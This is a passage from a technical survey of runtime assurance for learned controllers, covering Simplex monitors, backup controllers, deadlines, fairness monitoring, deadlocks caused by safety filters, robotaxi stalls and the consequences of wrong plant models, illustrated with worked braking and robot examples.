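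- The system must answer every request within three time units.

Suppose one rule forbids logins until a set number of clock ticks have passed since a failure, and another requires each request to be answered within a set number of ticks. Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. It cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can block every login until enough ticks have passed. The request rule is violated when a tick occurs and the request is still unanswered, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. Until then the run complies, so there is no reason to halt the system, and halting it would not produce an answer.

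From this, Basin and colleagues show that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold. First, every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that ends with a preventable event and that no continuation can make compliant. Second, the empty run must comply. Third, a computer must be able to decide which finite runs can still be made compliant. Basin and colleagues also show that an algorithm can check enforceability for rules written as finite-state machines or in a temporal logic with time limits, although the check can require a great deal of computation. No such algorithm exists for rules that need an unlimited memory stack.

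Engineers can make "never hit the wall" enforceable for a car by restating it as a rule about the last event the monitor can prevent, which is the command that takes the car out of the safe set. The monitor cannot prevent the collision itself, because a car driving at a wall hits it simply by continuing to move.

### Deadlines

Adding a deadline to "reach the runway" makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce it, because halting the system doesn't stop the clock. A monitor with a backup controller can enforce it if the backup can get the aircraft to the runway in time.

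The plant's state then has to include the time remaining. Suppose an aircraft must land within ten minutes and the backup flies towards the runway at 60 m/s. If *d* is the distance to the runway in metres and *r* the remaining time in seconds, the safe set is *d* ≤ 60*r*. If the learned controller circles 20 km from the runway, the backup needs 333 seconds to get there, so the monitor has to switch after about four and a half minutes. If the backup could only circle safely, no airborne state would be in the safe set, because switching to the backup would never get the aircraft landed in time.

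Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, extend work they first published in 2023 and construct such monitors automatically. Besides rules that must always hold, their method accepts deadlines of the form

G(*ψ* → F[0, *t*] *φ*),

which means that whenever *ψ* happens, *φ* must follow within time *t*. Researchers call this bounded liveness. The method translates the rule into a small automaton with a clock, which enters a "bad" state if the deadline passes. It then combines this automaton with models of the plant and the backup, and computes every state that the combination can reach from a given starting region. The computation stops when it finds no new states. If none of the states it has found is bad, the backup meets every deadline from all of them, and they serve as the monitor's safe set.

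This proof fails if the backup itself can miss a deadline, because a bad state is then reachable. In that case, Maderbacher and colleagues' procedure ends without producing a monitor. The backup must be able to meet deadlines as well as keep the plant safe, because only the backup can meet a deadline if the primary controller doesn't act on it.

The method was tested in simulations of two connected water tanks. Neither tank may fill beyond 0.8 m, and if the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 m, it must rise to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. One of the primary controllers never added water. The monitor let it continue after the level had fallen below 0.12 m and switched to the backup at the last moment when the tank could still reach 0.3 m in time.

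The other test used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car had to stay on the track and leave the curbs within two time units of touching them. At first, only a region around the middle of the track was known to be safe. Whenever the primary controller was about to take the car out of that region, the software tried to prove during the drive that the backup could also recover from the new state. Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer, and each lap after the first needed only about 40 proofs. The car model ignored acceleration, so speed changed instantly. The backup steered to the middle of the track and stopped, so it could meet the curb deadline but not finish a lap.

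Maderbacher and colleagues know of no earlier Simplex design that enforced temporal-logic properties other than rules that must always hold. But the design by Abate and colleagues comes close. It already combined a backup with monitors for all safety properties in their temporal logic, including rules about the order in which a machine completes its tasks.

Deadlines can also apply to recovery. Desai and colleagues require only that the backup eventually make it possible to hand control back. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes backup controllers that must return the plant to the primary controller's region within a fixed time while keeping it inside a larger safe region.

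### Requirements that compare several runs

The requirement "treat two passengers alike" does not meet Schneider's first condition if each passenger is screened in a separate run, because each decision may look reasonable on its own and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Confidentiality is another example. As Schneider explains, whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run can't show.

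A monitor can't confirm or refute some hyperproperties, however many runs it observes. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) discusses a rule for systems that can start in a secret or a public state. Every run must look the same to an outsider as some run that starts in a public state, so that nobody can infer a secret start. If a run has no such counterpart yet, the monitor can't report a violation, because one may turn up later. Even if every run so far has a counterpart, the monitor can't report compliance, because the next run may lack one.

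Chalupa and colleagues resolve this by giving the monitor a function that constructs possible runs. If the function produces at least every run that can start in a public state, and none of these looks like the observed run, the monitor has proved a violation. The monitor thus needs reliable information about what the system could have done, much as a runtime assurance monitor needs a plant model.

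Preventing violations is harder still. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) point out that halting a program may itself leak information, since an attacker can learn something from seeing it stop. For a fixed number of runs that take place side by side, they give an algorithm that corrects the outputs, provided the rule requires all runs to relate to each other in a certain way and any violation becomes unavoidable at some finite point. For an unlimited number of runs that follow one another, they prove that the problem is undecidable in general, but they solve restricted versions, including one for safety properties. A fitness tracker that uploads a new stream of health data every day falls into this harder setting, because the monitor can't change what the tracker uploaded yesterday.

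A monitor can detect unfair treatment more easily if it watches all the decisions as one long run. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as fair if people whose data differ by at most *ε* receive decisions that differ by at most *δ*. The paper's monitor stores every past decision and compares each new one with those about similar people. For a finite list of decisions, this kind of fairness is a safety property, because a pair that breaks the rule stays in the record and proves the system unfair. A record without such a pair does not prove the system fair, since the next decision may create one. In tests, the monitor found violations within a few seconds per decision, even for neural networks with more than 350 million parameters. It alerts human experts to a violation but does not correct the decision.

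Fairness between groups depends on rates, such as the share of each group that the gate selects for screening. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can easily judge this kind of fairness over a finite run but not over an infinite one, because a gate that has selected too many people from one group so far may still even out the rates later. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. Its monitors can then estimate from a single long run how biased the system is, with an error bound for each estimate.

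## How a system can stay safe and never finish its task

The safety theorem does not guarantee that the machine will complete its task. Reaching the goal is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and it can fail even when every premise of the theorem holds. The backup may never return control, control may keep passing back and forth, or a safety filter may stop the machine before it reaches the goal.

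### A backup that keeps control

In the traditional Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently or until a person re-enables the primary controller (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, starts from a basic design that does not specify when the backup must return control. The paper's safety proof covers every run of this design, including those in which the backup keeps flying long after the danger has passed.

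Permanent fallback makes sense if a takeover reveals a fault that someone should repair before the controller flies again. But a learned controller may come near the boundary many times in an ordinary mission. Desai and colleagues simulated a drone that visited random points for 104 hours, and its backups took control 109 times. If each takeover had been permanent, the average mission would have lasted less than an hour.

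Their design avoids this by requiring the backup to eventually return the plant to the inner region, where the primary controller takes over again. In the simulation, the primary controllers had control more than 96% of the time.

A backup that can only stop the machine may not meet this condition. The drone's battery monitor, for example, has a backup that lands the drone and gives up control only once the charge is above 85%. Desai and colleagues consider this design well-formed, but landing does not charge a battery, so the condition holds only if someone recharges the drone. The backup is also in control at the start, so a drone with 80% charge would never set off.

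Slagel and colleagues, summarising earlier work on Simplex, call a state recoverable if the backup keeps the plant safe from there and eventually gives control back. A monitor that keeps the plant in recoverable states therefore has to switch to the backup while it can still do both.

They prove something weaker for their own designs. In one design, a drone flying between tall buildings meets another aircraft coming the other way. The backup controller keeps the drone's forward speed, moves it sideways, and hands control back to the primary controller once the other aircraft is far enough behind. The proof shows that at least one possible run returns to a state where the primary controller may fly. It does not show that every run does, partly because the model allows a run to end at any moment. The model also assumes that the other aircraft never turns around.

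### Control that passes back and forth

Even if the backup returns control, the system may never reach its goal, because the primary controller may repeat its mistake. Suppose a drone's goal lies behind a building and its primary controller, which is learned, flies straight at the building. The backup flies the drone back to the inner region and returns control to the primary controller, which flies at the building again. If both controllers react only to the current state and the drone returns to exactly the same state, this cycle never ends, even though the design meets all of Desai and colleagues' conditions. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) distinguishes such livelock, in which machines keep adjusting their motion without progress, from deadlock, in which they stand still.

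Designers often limit frequent switching by making the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for the backup to take over. Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that drives among round obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over if an obstacle would be closer than 0.41 m at the next step. It returns control only when no obstacle is within 0.81 m. This gap gives the learned controller at least 0.4 seconds before the next takeover. It limits how often control switches, but the rover could still keep returning to the same obstacle forever.

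Two other features of the design make that unlikely. After braking, the backup drives off in a randomly chosen safe direction, so the rover rarely returns to the same state. The learned controller also keeps training while the backup drives, and receives a large penalty for every command that would have caused a takeover.

Phan and colleagues tested the learned controller on its own from 1,000 starting points, before and after this extra training. Each run ended when the rover reached the target, when the controller gave a command that would have caused a takeover, or after 50 seconds.

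| Updates to the learned controller | Reached the target | Would have caused a takeover | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| About 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| About 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

The runs in the last column had no interventions and stayed safe, but they did not finish. The number of these runs rose before it fell, so a controller that causes fewer takeovers does not necessarily get stuck less often.

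Phan and colleagues also propose a different test for returning control to the learned controller. The monitor simulates the learned controller for some time ahead and returns control only if the backup would not have to take over again in that time. This prevents takeovers from repeating in quick succession. But if the learned controller would make the same mistake from every state the backup can reach, the test always fails and the backup keeps control permanently.

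### A robot that stops at a disc

A safety filter has no backup that could hold on to control, but it can stop the machine by cancelling the primary controller's command. Consider a robot on a flat floor whose controller sets its velocity directly. The goal is at (3, 0), with distances in metres, and the robot must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the origin. At position *p*, the primary controller commands the velocity

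*u* = (3, 0) − *p*,

which points straight at the goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer.

The filter limits how fast the robot may approach the disc. At the edge, it removes the part of the commanded velocity *u* that points into the disc and keeps the part along the edge. If *n* is the outward unit vector and *n*·*u* is negative, the filtered command is *u* − (*n*·*u*)*n*.

At the point (−1, 0), the command is *u* = (4, 0) and the outward direction is *n* = (−1, 0), so *n*·*u* = −4. The filtered command is

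(4, 0) − (−4)(−1, 0) = (0, 0).

The robot stands still 4 m from its goal, although the path around the disc is clear. The primary controller keeps commanding 4 m/s towards the goal and the filter keeps cancelling that command, while every premise of the safety theorem holds.

Now suppose someone pushes the robot a little way round the edge, by an angle *θ* measured at the centre of the disc. The robot is then at (−cos *θ*, sin *θ*), and the command is (3 + cos *θ*, −sin *θ*). The part of this command along the edge gives

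*θ*′ = 3 sin *θ*,

where *θ*′ is the rate at which the angle changes. For a small positive *θ* the angle grows, and for a small negative *θ* it becomes more negative, so the robot moves away from the resting point in either case. After a push of only 1°, the robot takes 1.7 seconds to reach an angle of 109.5°. From there the straight line to the goal no longer crosses the disc, and the filter stops interfering. Noise in the sensors or motors would probably free a real robot in the same way.

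A flat wall behaves differently. Replace the disc with a wall 10 m long that faces the robot at *x* = −1, with its middle at *y* = 0. At (−1, *y*) the command is (4, −*y*). The filter removes the 4 and leaves

*y*′ = −*y*,

so the robot slides back to the middle. Even if someone pushes it 4 m sideways, it is within 20 cm of the middle again after three seconds. To get free, it would have to go almost 5 m, to the end of the wall.

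Moving 30° round the disc reduces the distance to the goal from 4 m to 3.9 m, while moving 1 m along the wall increases it to 4.12 m. The primary controller always reduces the distance as directly as it can, so the robot gets trapped where sliding either way would increase it.

### How common these resting points are

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, derived a general test for such traps. Their controller is slightly different from a filter on a separate primary controller. It solves a single optimisation problem with a strict safety condition and a softer condition that a function *V*, which measures how far the robot is from the goal, must fall. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, a resting point on an obstacle's edge attracts nearby robots if, in the direction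 along the edge,

*V*″ − *c h*″ > 0.

Here *h* is the margin to the obstacle, *c* is the ratio of the slopes of *V* and *h* at that point, and the two dashes mark second derivatives, which measure curvature. If *V* is half the squared distance to the goal, the left-hand side is 1 − 4 × 1 = −3 for the disc and 1 − 4 × 0 = 1 for the wall. These values match the motion worked out above, where the robot leaves the disc's resting point at a rate of 3 and returns to the wall's at a rate of 1.

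A robot can also get stuck behind a round obstacle. In a simulation by Reis and colleagues, the obstacle was a disc of radius 1.5, and *V* weighted errors in one direction six times as heavily as errors in the other. Robots, including one that had started well clear of the disc, came to rest on the side facing away from the goal.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies filters of the kind in the example. It assumes a primary controller that, without the filter, brings the plant to its goal from any starting point, so any failure to arrive comes from the filter. It proves that every unwanted resting point lies on the boundary of the safe set. The designer cannot remove such a point by choosing a different function for the margin or by changing how fast the filter lets the margin shrink, because neither affects the point's position.

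For plants with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, the number *k* of resting points is odd, provided that each point is either a trap, which attracts everything nearby, or a saddle, which the plant leaves after almost any small push. Of these points, (*k* + 1)/2 are saddles and (*k* − 1)/2 are traps. The disc has one saddle and no trap. A wall with rounded ends has a trap in the middle and a saddle at each end.

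The number can't be zero unless the plant can circle forever. The robot passes the disc on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and between these two groups there must be some from which it does neither. Mestres and colleagues use a known theorem to the same effect, that when there is a bounded obstacle, no controller of this type can safely bring the plant to its goal from every starting point.

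They also constructed two worse cases. In one, the plant can come to rest anywhere along a line segment, whichever linear controller the designer chooses. In the other, which has three state variables, the plant circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle. A monitor that checked for standstills would fail to detect this, because the plant never stops moving.

### What it takes to remove them

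Mestres and colleagues describe a class of safe sets without unwanted resting points. To build one, the designer needs a Lyapunov function, which keeps decreasing under the primary controller until the plant reaches its goal. The safe set is all states where this function is below some value, so the filter never has to intervene. But an engineer who has such a function has already proved that the primary controller stays inside the set, and no such function is available for most learned controllers.

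Reis and colleagues add a progress condition to the optimisation. Resting points on the edge occur where the direction in which *V* falls fastest points straight into the obstacle, so their controller rotates *V* around the goal whenever the robot is close to such a point. They prove that no resting points on the edge remain, assuming that the controller can influence every state variable directly and that *V* is not the same in all directions. The second assumption rules out the ordinary distance to the goal, which rotation doesn't change. They don't prove that the robot reaches the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) also locates all possible resting points, for a broad class of plants, and modifies the optimisation.

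Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extend the analysis to several obstacles. They call *V* compatible with the obstacles if the goal is the only resting point that attracts the plant, and they give a method for reshaping *V* until it is. The method covers two classes of plants and requires *V* and the margins to be quadratic functions. They also warn against an earlier remedy that disturbs the safety conditions to move the plant off an unwanted resting point. This can push a plant resting on the boundary out of the safe set, and according to Mestres and colleagues, all of a filter's unwanted resting points are on the boundary.

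A designer could instead disturb the primary controller's command before the filter checks it. The safety guarantee would still apply because it holds for any command. But a small disturbance would free the robot only from a saddle point, like the one at the disc, and not from the middle of the wall.

### Robots that block each other

If the obstacle is another robot with its own filter, both can come to a standstill. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe such a deadlock as an equilibrium of forces, as if each robot's pull towards its goal balanced the push from its neighbours. They prove that deadlocked states exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set. The difficulty of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They also prove that the robots reach their goals under their method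 for resolving deadlocks, which they simulated with two and three robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) adds that a deadlock arises just when safety is about to fail, so the filters are working correctly when the robots get stuck.

Sinhmar and colleagues try to make indecision unstable, so that robots leave a deadlock just as the single robot leaves the disc. Each robot stays on its path and changes only its speed. It estimates from its neighbours' positions and velocities whether it would reach a crossing first, then speeds up if it would and slows down if it wouldn't. This increases the difference in arrival times, which strengthens the robot's decision, so even a tiny difference soon settles which robot goes first. The robots need no communication or fixed priorities. The proof that they avoid collisions, deadlock and livelock requires that sensing range,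 response times and motor limits meet stated bounds. Robots that meet head-on may still need a new path.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) lets the designer specify how much each robot yields to each of the others. It gives conditions that exclude deadlock, but some of them apply to the primary controller, which therefore can't be an arbitrary black box.

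A design for warehouse vehicles avoids this restriction. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers floors with one-way lanes divided into segments, each with a fixed capacity. Only the front vehicle can leave a segment. Suppose the four segments around a block each have room for two vehicles and are full, and every front vehicle's route leads into the next segment. Then none of the eight vehicles can ever move unless someone changes a route.

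OpenRing lets any planner propose routes and an order of passage, but a guard checks every move and every change of route. If a move would fill a segment, the guard looks up where the front vehicle in that segment has to go next. If the next segment is also full, the guard checks the front vehicle there, and so on. If this chain leads back to the first segment, the guard blocks the move. A fixed order of passage can also stop traffic even when every segment has room, so OpenRing drops the planner's order after a limited time.

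Lin and colleagues tested three planners on eight floors. When the vehicles had to keep the planned order and there was no guard, 80 of 126 runs ended in deadlock. With OpenRing, none of the 126 did.

The planner can be a black box because "never close a ring of full segments" is a safety property, which a guard can enforce by refusing moves. Every segment must have room for at least two vehicles, and the vehicles are certain to make progress only once disturbances, such as people in the way, have ended. For all vehicles to leave the floor, new ones must also stop arriving.

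### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and the company suspended its service. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the cars manually.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" first, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Remote staff answer these requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo said the delays contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed, as quoted by Hoodline (2025).

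A car that waits for an answer from remote staff makes progress only if an answer comes. This usually works because few cars need an answer at the same time, but in a power cut hundreds need one at once. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. After twenty minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait ten minutes. Each waiting car also blocks others, which may then need help themselves. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) pointed to the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff altogether.

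Waymo had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating their software to give them more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Cars got stuck for other reasons in 2026. In July, robotaxis idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with an empty battery can't move even when the road ahead clears. In November, Waymo again paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

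## What happens when the plant model is wrong

The robot that stops at the disc never reaches its goal, but it never hits anything, because every premise of the safety theorem holds. If the plant model is wrong, a machine can crash even though its monitor and backup do exactly what engineers proved they would.

Suppose engineers computed the car's safe set for brakes that deliver 8 m/s², but a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s². At 50 m from the wall, the monitor allows speeds up to 28.3 m/s, although the highest safe speed on this road is 22.4 m/s. The learned controller drives at 28.3 m/s, the monitor switches to the backup, and the backup brakes as hard as it can. The car needs 80 m to stop, so it hits the wall 2.2 seconds later at 17.3 m/s, or about 62 km/h.

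Much smaller errors also cause crashes. A car on the boundary of the safe set has *v*² = 2*ad*, and by the time it reaches the wall, its brakes have reduced *v*² by 2*a*′*d*, where *a*′ is the braking they really deliver. It therefore hits the wall at

*v* √(1 − *a*′/*a*).

If the brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the car hits the wall at 32% of its initial speed, which is 8.9 m/s in the example. If they are 1% weaker, it hits the wall at 10% of its initial speed, or 2.8 m/s.

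Delays have a similar effect. Suppose the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and the model leaves this out. At 28.3 m/s the car covers 2.8 m before it starts to slow down, so it hits the wall at 6.7 m/s even on a dry road, and at 18.1 m/s on the wet one. With a delay *τ*, the correct condition is

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

which lowers the limit at 50 m to 27.5 m/s on the dry road and 21.9 m/s on the wet one. The time between two runs of the monitor lowers it further.

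### Building the error into the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues write that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models precisely. Engineers can make the model more detailed, but this takes a lot of work, and the more complex model sometimes predicts worse than the simple one. They can also keep the simple model and add a term for everything it leaves out:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u* + *g*₂(*x*)*w*, with *w* in *W*.

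Here *x* is the state, *x*′ its rate of change, *u* the command and *w* the disturbance, such as wind or a slope. *W* contains every disturbance value the engineers consider possible. A safe set is robust if the backup always keeps the plant inside it, however the disturbance varies over time within *W*.

If the car's brakes deliver anything between 5 and 8 m/s², the robust safe set is *v*² ≤ 10*d*. On a dry road, where the car brakes at 8 m/s², the margin 10*d* − *v*² grows at a rate of 6*v*. This leaves some room for other errors, so a car that a gust has pushed just over the boundary gets back inside. Hobbs and colleagues recommend backups that return the plant to the safe set in this way, because the ordinary proof doesn't cover a plant that has left it.

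A safety filter must find a command that satisfies its condition for every *w* in *W*, which amounts to infinitely many conditions. If *W* has flat faces and finitely many corners, the filter only needs to check the corners, because the condition is linear in *w* and therefore strictest at one of them. For a car with one range for the slope and another for the wind, there are four corners.

A monitor that simulates the backup has to replace the single predicted path with a region that contains every possible path. For some plants, it can compute a box around this region with one simulation that uses twice as many variables, half for the lower limits and half for the upper. The whole box must end up in a set from which the plant is known to be safe.

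The robust safe set lowers the car's maximum speed at 50 m to 22.4 m/s, even on a dry road. The guarantee also still depends on the brakes delivering at least 5 m/s². On snow that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 83 m to stop from 22.4 m/s, so it hits the wall at 14.1 m/s. Engineers can choose a lower bound, but if they allow for complete brake failure, the safe set contains only cars that aren't approaching the wall. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) state in *ModelPlex* that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

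In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars to measure how wider bounds restrict the primary controller. Their monitor predicts the region the car could reach within a second and switches to the backup controller if this region touches an obstacle. The model has three constants that describe how the car responds to the throttle. The researchers let these constants vary by a given percentage and recorded how often the primary controller stayed in control.

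| Uncertainty in the constants | Primary controller in control | Size of the predicted region, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 63% | 5.0 |
| 30% | 45% | 8.3 |
| 40% | 37% | 13.6 |

With an uncertainty of 10%, the predicted region more than doubled, but the primary controller was in control for just as much of the time, probably because the track had room to spare. With larger uncertainties, the region touched walls and obstacles more often. These figures are for a car that is given its exact position. When the car had to estimate its position, an uncertainty of 45% left the primary controller in control less than 2% of the time.

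### Errors in simulated paths

Many monitors have no formula for the safe set and simulate the backup instead. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they go. For the car on the wet road, the model overestimates the braking by 3 m/s², so after *t* seconds of braking the real car is 1.5*t*² metres closer to the wall than the simulated one. The gap is 1.5 m after one second, 6 m after two and 13.5 m after three.

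The monitor can use a shorter simulation if engineers have found a larger set of states in which the path may safely end. For the car, the simulation could end at a low speed with plenty of room left, instead of at a standstill. But such large sets are hard to compute for complex machines.

A simulation can also miss a collision because it computes the path only at separate moments. Suppose a monitor computes the position of a simulated drone every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, these positions are 2 m apart, so the path could pass through a wall 20 cm thick between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling good enough for most practical purposes, but it doesn't strictly prove safety. Smaller steps reduce the problem. Requiring every computed position to be more than 1 m from the nearest obstacle removes it, because the drone is always within 0.05 seconds, and therefore 1 m, of a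 computed position.

### Checking the model during operation

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file that contains a model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and proving the model safe doesn't make any car safer. Someone also has to show that the model fits the machine, and testing before use can't show this for every road and every worn part. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, therefore checks during operation whether the machine is moving as the verified model allows.

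Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a flow *f* of at most 1 litre per second in either direction, and it runs at least every *ε* seconds. To keep the level *x* from passing the maximum *m* before the next run, the flow must be at most (*m* − *x*)/*ε*. ModelPlex turns this model into a test on two successive measurements. If *x* is the old level, *x*⁺ the new one and *t* the time between them, the test is

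−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, *x*⁺ = *x* + *ft*, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*.

A theorem prover derives the test from the model, which avoids mistakes people easily make when writing such conditions by hand. The prover runs before the system goes into service, so the monitor only has to do simple arithmetic.

If the machine started in a permitted state and the measurements pass the test, the model allows the move the machine made. The safety proof covers every move the model allows, so the new state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses ModelPlex with a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the proof.

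The method produces three monitors:

- The model monitor compares the last two measured states and raises an alarm if the model can't explain the change.
- The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect and replaces it if the verified controller would not have been allowed to give it.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the command could make the next state unsafe if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated bound.

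Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.5, and the controller runs once a second. The controller monitor allows a flow of 0.5 litres per second, which would fill the tank exactly. But the valve sticks, and 1 litre flows in. The model monitor detects the difference at the next measurement, after half a litre has spilled. The prediction monitor would have prevented the spill if its bound had allowed for an extra 0.5 litres per second, because it would have rejected any inflow at 9.5 litres.

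Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the model monitor may detect a deviation only after the system has become unsafe. The monitor also can't detect an error in a part of the model that the machine isn't using. While the car on the wet road holds its speed, its motion fits the model, because the model is wrong only about braking. The error first shows when the backup controller starts to brake. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a speed of 27.5 m/s, but the car is going 27.8 m/s.

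The monitor might ignore this difference of 0.3 m/s, since it needs some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out. Even if it raises the alarm immediately, the car is 47.2 m from the wall and needs 77 m to stop. The alarm can't prevent the crash because the backup is already braking as hard as it can.

In other situations an alarm can come early enough. If a car rolls downhill faster than its model predicts, the error may show up long before the car reaches a wall. A designer could also have the car test its grip by braking hard for a moment while there is still plenty of room. Mitsch and Platzer add that engineers should revise the model if alarms are frequent.

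An alarm triggers a fail-safe action that engineers have proved safe only for the verified model, so the proof no longer applies when the machine's motion doesn't fit that model. Mitsch and Platzer therefore promise provable safety only if the deviation is bounded. Without a bound, their monitors still detect deviations at each measurement and start the fail-safe action as early as possible, but that action may not keep the machine safe.

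The fail-safe action must also work under the bounded deviation for as long as it is in control. Suppose the car's prediction monitor allows for braking as weak as 5 m/s² over the next 0.1 seconds, but still uses the safe set *v*² ≤ 16*d*. It would switch to the backup slightly earlier, at about 27.5 m/s instead of 28.3 m/s, but the car would still hit the wall. The car is safe only if engineers also build the weaker braking into the safe set, as in *v*² ≤ 10*d*.

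Unlike an ordinary Simplex monitor, ModelPlex checks the plant as well as the commands. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the result on commodity robot hardware. This removes many possible errors in translating a verified model into software. Safety then depends on whether the physical model is faithful. The monitors check this during operation, but their measurements can be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the monitor can't fully observe.

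### Models fitted to data

Engineers often take the constants in a plant model from measurements. Musau and colleagues fitted the three constants for their racing car to recorded drives, once for the simulator and once for the real car. One constant, which describes the motor, was about nine times as large for the simulator as for the real car. The fitted models predicted the validation drives well, with mean squared errors of 0.003 in simulation and less than 0.001 on hardware. But a low average error does not limit how large a single error can be, so a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong when safety depends on it.

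A bound estimated from data usually holds only with some probability. Suppose engineers measure 99 emergency stops and compute the safe set from the weakest braking they recorded. If the next stop comes from the same mix of roads, tyres and weather, the chance that its braking is weaker than that is at most 1 in 100. For a fleet that makes 1,000 emergency stops a year, this could mean about ten stops that fall short of the bound. If all 99 measurements come from dry roads, the calculation doesn't apply to wet roads.

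Researchers have also used machine learning to speed up the monitor's predictions. Musau and colleagues describe a method by Allen and colleagues that uses learned models to approximate the set of reachable states. The method cut computing time by four orders of magnitude, but it gives only statistical guarantees.

A machine can also update its model while it operates. This is easiest with a monitor that simulates the backup because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the software needs only new simulation parameters, not a new safe set. However, an update can leave the machine outside the states that are safe under the new model. If the car is traveling at 28 m/s and is 50 m from an obstacle when its model is updated to show that the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the new model is correct, but no command can prevent the crash.

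It is safer to start with a pessimistic bound and relax it as evidence comes in. The car could first assume it can brake at 5 m/s² and raise this to 8 m/s² after measuring good grip. Each update enlarges the safe set, so it can't leave the car outside that set. But the grip may be worse further along the road, and then the car has to assume less braking again, possibly too late. The designer therefore also needs a bound on how quickly conditions can change.

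### Thirty-four crashes in simulation

In a 104-hour simulation by Desai and colleagues, a drone flew about 1,500 km. A backup took over 109 times, and the researchers report that each takeover averted a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. If these crashes were separate from the 109 successful interventions, the design failed in almost a quarter of all emergencies.

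All 34 crashes happened because the backup ran too late, not because the model of the drone's flight was wrong. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which runs programs by set deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but left testing this to future work.

The simulation could not reveal every kind of model error. It had no wind, and all obstacles were stationary and known in advance. The researchers also assumed that the software estimating the drone's state was accurate within known bounds. Under these conditions, runtime assurance slowed the drone, but much less than using the backup alone did. On one test course the drone took 10 seconds with the fast, unsafe controller, 14 seconds with runtime assurance and 24 seconds with only the backup.

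### Small racing cars

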